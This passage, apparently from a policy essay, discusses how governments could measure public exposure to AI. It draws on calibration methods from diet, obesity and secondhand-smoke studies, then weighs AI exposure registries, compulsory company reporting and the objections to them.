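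The 450 women drank water containing harmless heavy isotopes. How quickly these left the body showed how much energy each woman used, which equals the energy she ate if her weight was stable. *Estimation of Energy Intake by a Food Frequency Questionnaire* reports that the women's questionnaires implied an average of 1,455 kilocalories a day, 72 percent of the measured 2,023. An equation that combined the questionnaire with BMI, age and ethnicity explained about 42 percent of the variation in the measurements, and the researchers could apply it to the women they had not measured.

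Neuhouser, Prentice and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Capacity for Food and Nutrient Intake Assessment in Population Sciences Research*, report that corrected intakes revealed links between energy and heart disease, cancer and diabetes. But the corrected values depend heavily on BMI, and the links shrink or vanish when researchers control for BMI separately. An equation that estimated AI exposure mostly from age would have the same weakness. It could give a good average for people in their seventies, but it could not show which of them had the most contact with AI, which researchers need to know to study harm.

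Health researchers also use calibration to estimate how common something is, which is closer to what a government needs. *Redrawing the US Obesity Landscape* (Ward, Long and colleagues, 2016) corrected the self-reported height and weight of 386,795 people with data from a survey that measured people, because the self-reports made obesity look rarer than it was. A later study, *Cause-specific years of life lost attributable to non-optimal body mass index*, used measurements of 56,981 people to correct about nine million self-reports. It ran the rest of the analysis on ten corrected versions of the data, so that the final margins of error included the uncertainty of the correction. Published estimates of AI exposure could account for the uncertainty of their own corrections in the same way.

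For AI, the closely measured group could be a tracked panel whose members also answer the survey question. But people who agree to be tracked may differ from those who refuse, as the women in the diet study may have.

Calibration works less well when people notice very little, as research on tobacco smoke shows. Max, Sung and Shi (2009), in *Who Is Exposed to Secondhand Smoke?*, found that tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, gave much higher rates of exposure than people's own reports. In *Secondhand smoke and aerosol exposure and awareness among non-smoking workers*, 660 of 746 workers at a smoke-free Japanese factory had measurable cotinine, but only 22 percent of them knew they had been exposed. Of the 86 with no measurable cotinine, 14 percent thought they had been exposed. Some of the 660 had only traces of cotinine, so they could hardly have noticed their exposure.

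The question barely separated exposed workers from unexposed ones, so correcting the answers to estimate exposure would be nearly hopeless. If an analyst assumed that 25 percent of exposed workers had noticed their exposure, when 22 percent had, the corrected estimate would be that 64 percent of the workforce was exposed. The true figure was 88 percent.

The same thing can happen with AI. In the earlier survey example, 36.5 percent of adults reported contact with AI, but 90 percent had actually had it. If a panel included 400 exposed people and 40 percent of them reported contact, the margin of error on that 40 percent would be about 5 points, and the corrected survey estimate could be anywhere from 79 to 100 percent. The full panel of about 444 people would by itself give an estimate of 90 percent, plus or minus 3 points.

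If the panel's members are typical of the population, the panel alone gives a better national total than the panel and survey combined. The survey becomes useful for regions and small groups, which a panel of 444 cannot cover.

### Registries and compulsory data sharing

Panels are small, and outsiders see company logs only when companies let them. Parikh and colleagues propose addressing these limits with "AI exposure registries", compulsory data sharing, independent audits, and ways for researchers to use data without seeing private details. They model the registries on pharmacovigilance, the system through which drug companies and doctors report suspected side effects after a medicine goes on sale. They argue that companies whose AI affects public health have a responsibility similar to drug companies' duty to monitor their products.

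Reports of drug side effects count people who may have been harmed, but not everyone who took the drug, so an AI registry built the same way would lack a denominator. To measure exposure, it would be more useful for each large service to report every month how many adults its AI reached, how contacts were spread among them, and which version of the system was running. Google's reports would have shown the jump in AI summaries about Covid when it happened. Aral and colleagues note that companies rarely announce the decisions behind such changes.

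The first of four main objections opponents can raise is privacy. Monthly totals with noise added would protect individuals, but they cannot show how the channels overlap, and linking people's records across companies would create a dangerous file. A panel of volunteers avoids this, because its members agree to the linking and the registry only has to supply the totals.

Small firms can reasonably object to the cost. The delivery company that wrote to Joan may have no record of which customers received an automated reply. The largest platforms already log nearly everything a return would need, so a law could start with them and with institutions that make decisions about many people. That would miss many small users of AI. Parikh and colleagues think existing surveys of the digital economy could cover part of this gap by adding questions on AI exposure at modest cost.

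The argument from trade secrets is weaker. Aral and colleagues measured how often Google shows summaries by sending it searches from outside, as a competitor could. A return would not have to reveal how a ranking program works. Data on how contacts are spread across users is more sensitive, because it shows how much a business depends on its heaviest users, but a government could publish it in broad bands after a delay.

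The hardest problem is that definitions date quickly. Parikh and colleagues warn that each new model, and each new product that includes one, changes what people are exposed to. A law that required companies to count "AI summaries" would miss an assistant that acts on a person's behalf. It would help to define contacts by what reaches the person, such as generated text, a ranked list or a decision, rather than by technique. When the definition changed, companies could report under both versions for a few months to preserve the trend, though some changes would still make old and new figures impossible to compare.

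Compulsory reports from platforms would still need checking against audits and panels, because platforms have interpreted the EU's moderation form in different ways.

### Which source for which decision

How precise an estimate has to be depends on what a government wants to do with it. An estimate that 70 to 100 percent of adults are exposed is enough to justify rules on labelling, because even the low end is most adults. The same range is too wide to show whether those rules reduced exposure by five percentage points. To apply a size threshold, a regulator only needs to know whether a service is above or below it, so a rough count is enough for a service far from the threshold, such as ChatGPT, but not for one close to it, such as Roblox.

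Other decisions need different quantities. A literacy programme aims to increase how many exposed people recognise AI, which a ministry can measure only by comparing people's answers with a record of what they encountered. Researchers who study harm need each person's amount of exposure linked to that person's health or other outcomes.

| Decision | Best source | Main error | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
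| Whether a service passes a size threshold | The company's count of people reached | Accounts that are not separate people, and the choice of counting method | Reach in a tracked panel, multiplied by the population |
| Whether disclosure rules work | Audits that post or request known AI content | Test items that differ from what people see | A sample of real posts, weighted by views |
| Which groups need protection | Caseload records by group for decisions, and panels by group for feeds | Missing or wrong information about who belongs to a group | A survey of which services each group uses |
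| Whether a literacy programme worked | The same survey question before and after, put to people in a tracked panel | Exposure that changes along with recognition | Usage records for the same period |
| Whether exposure causes harm | Panels or donated histories, linked to outcomes | Volunteers who differ from everyone else | The spread of doses in company logs |
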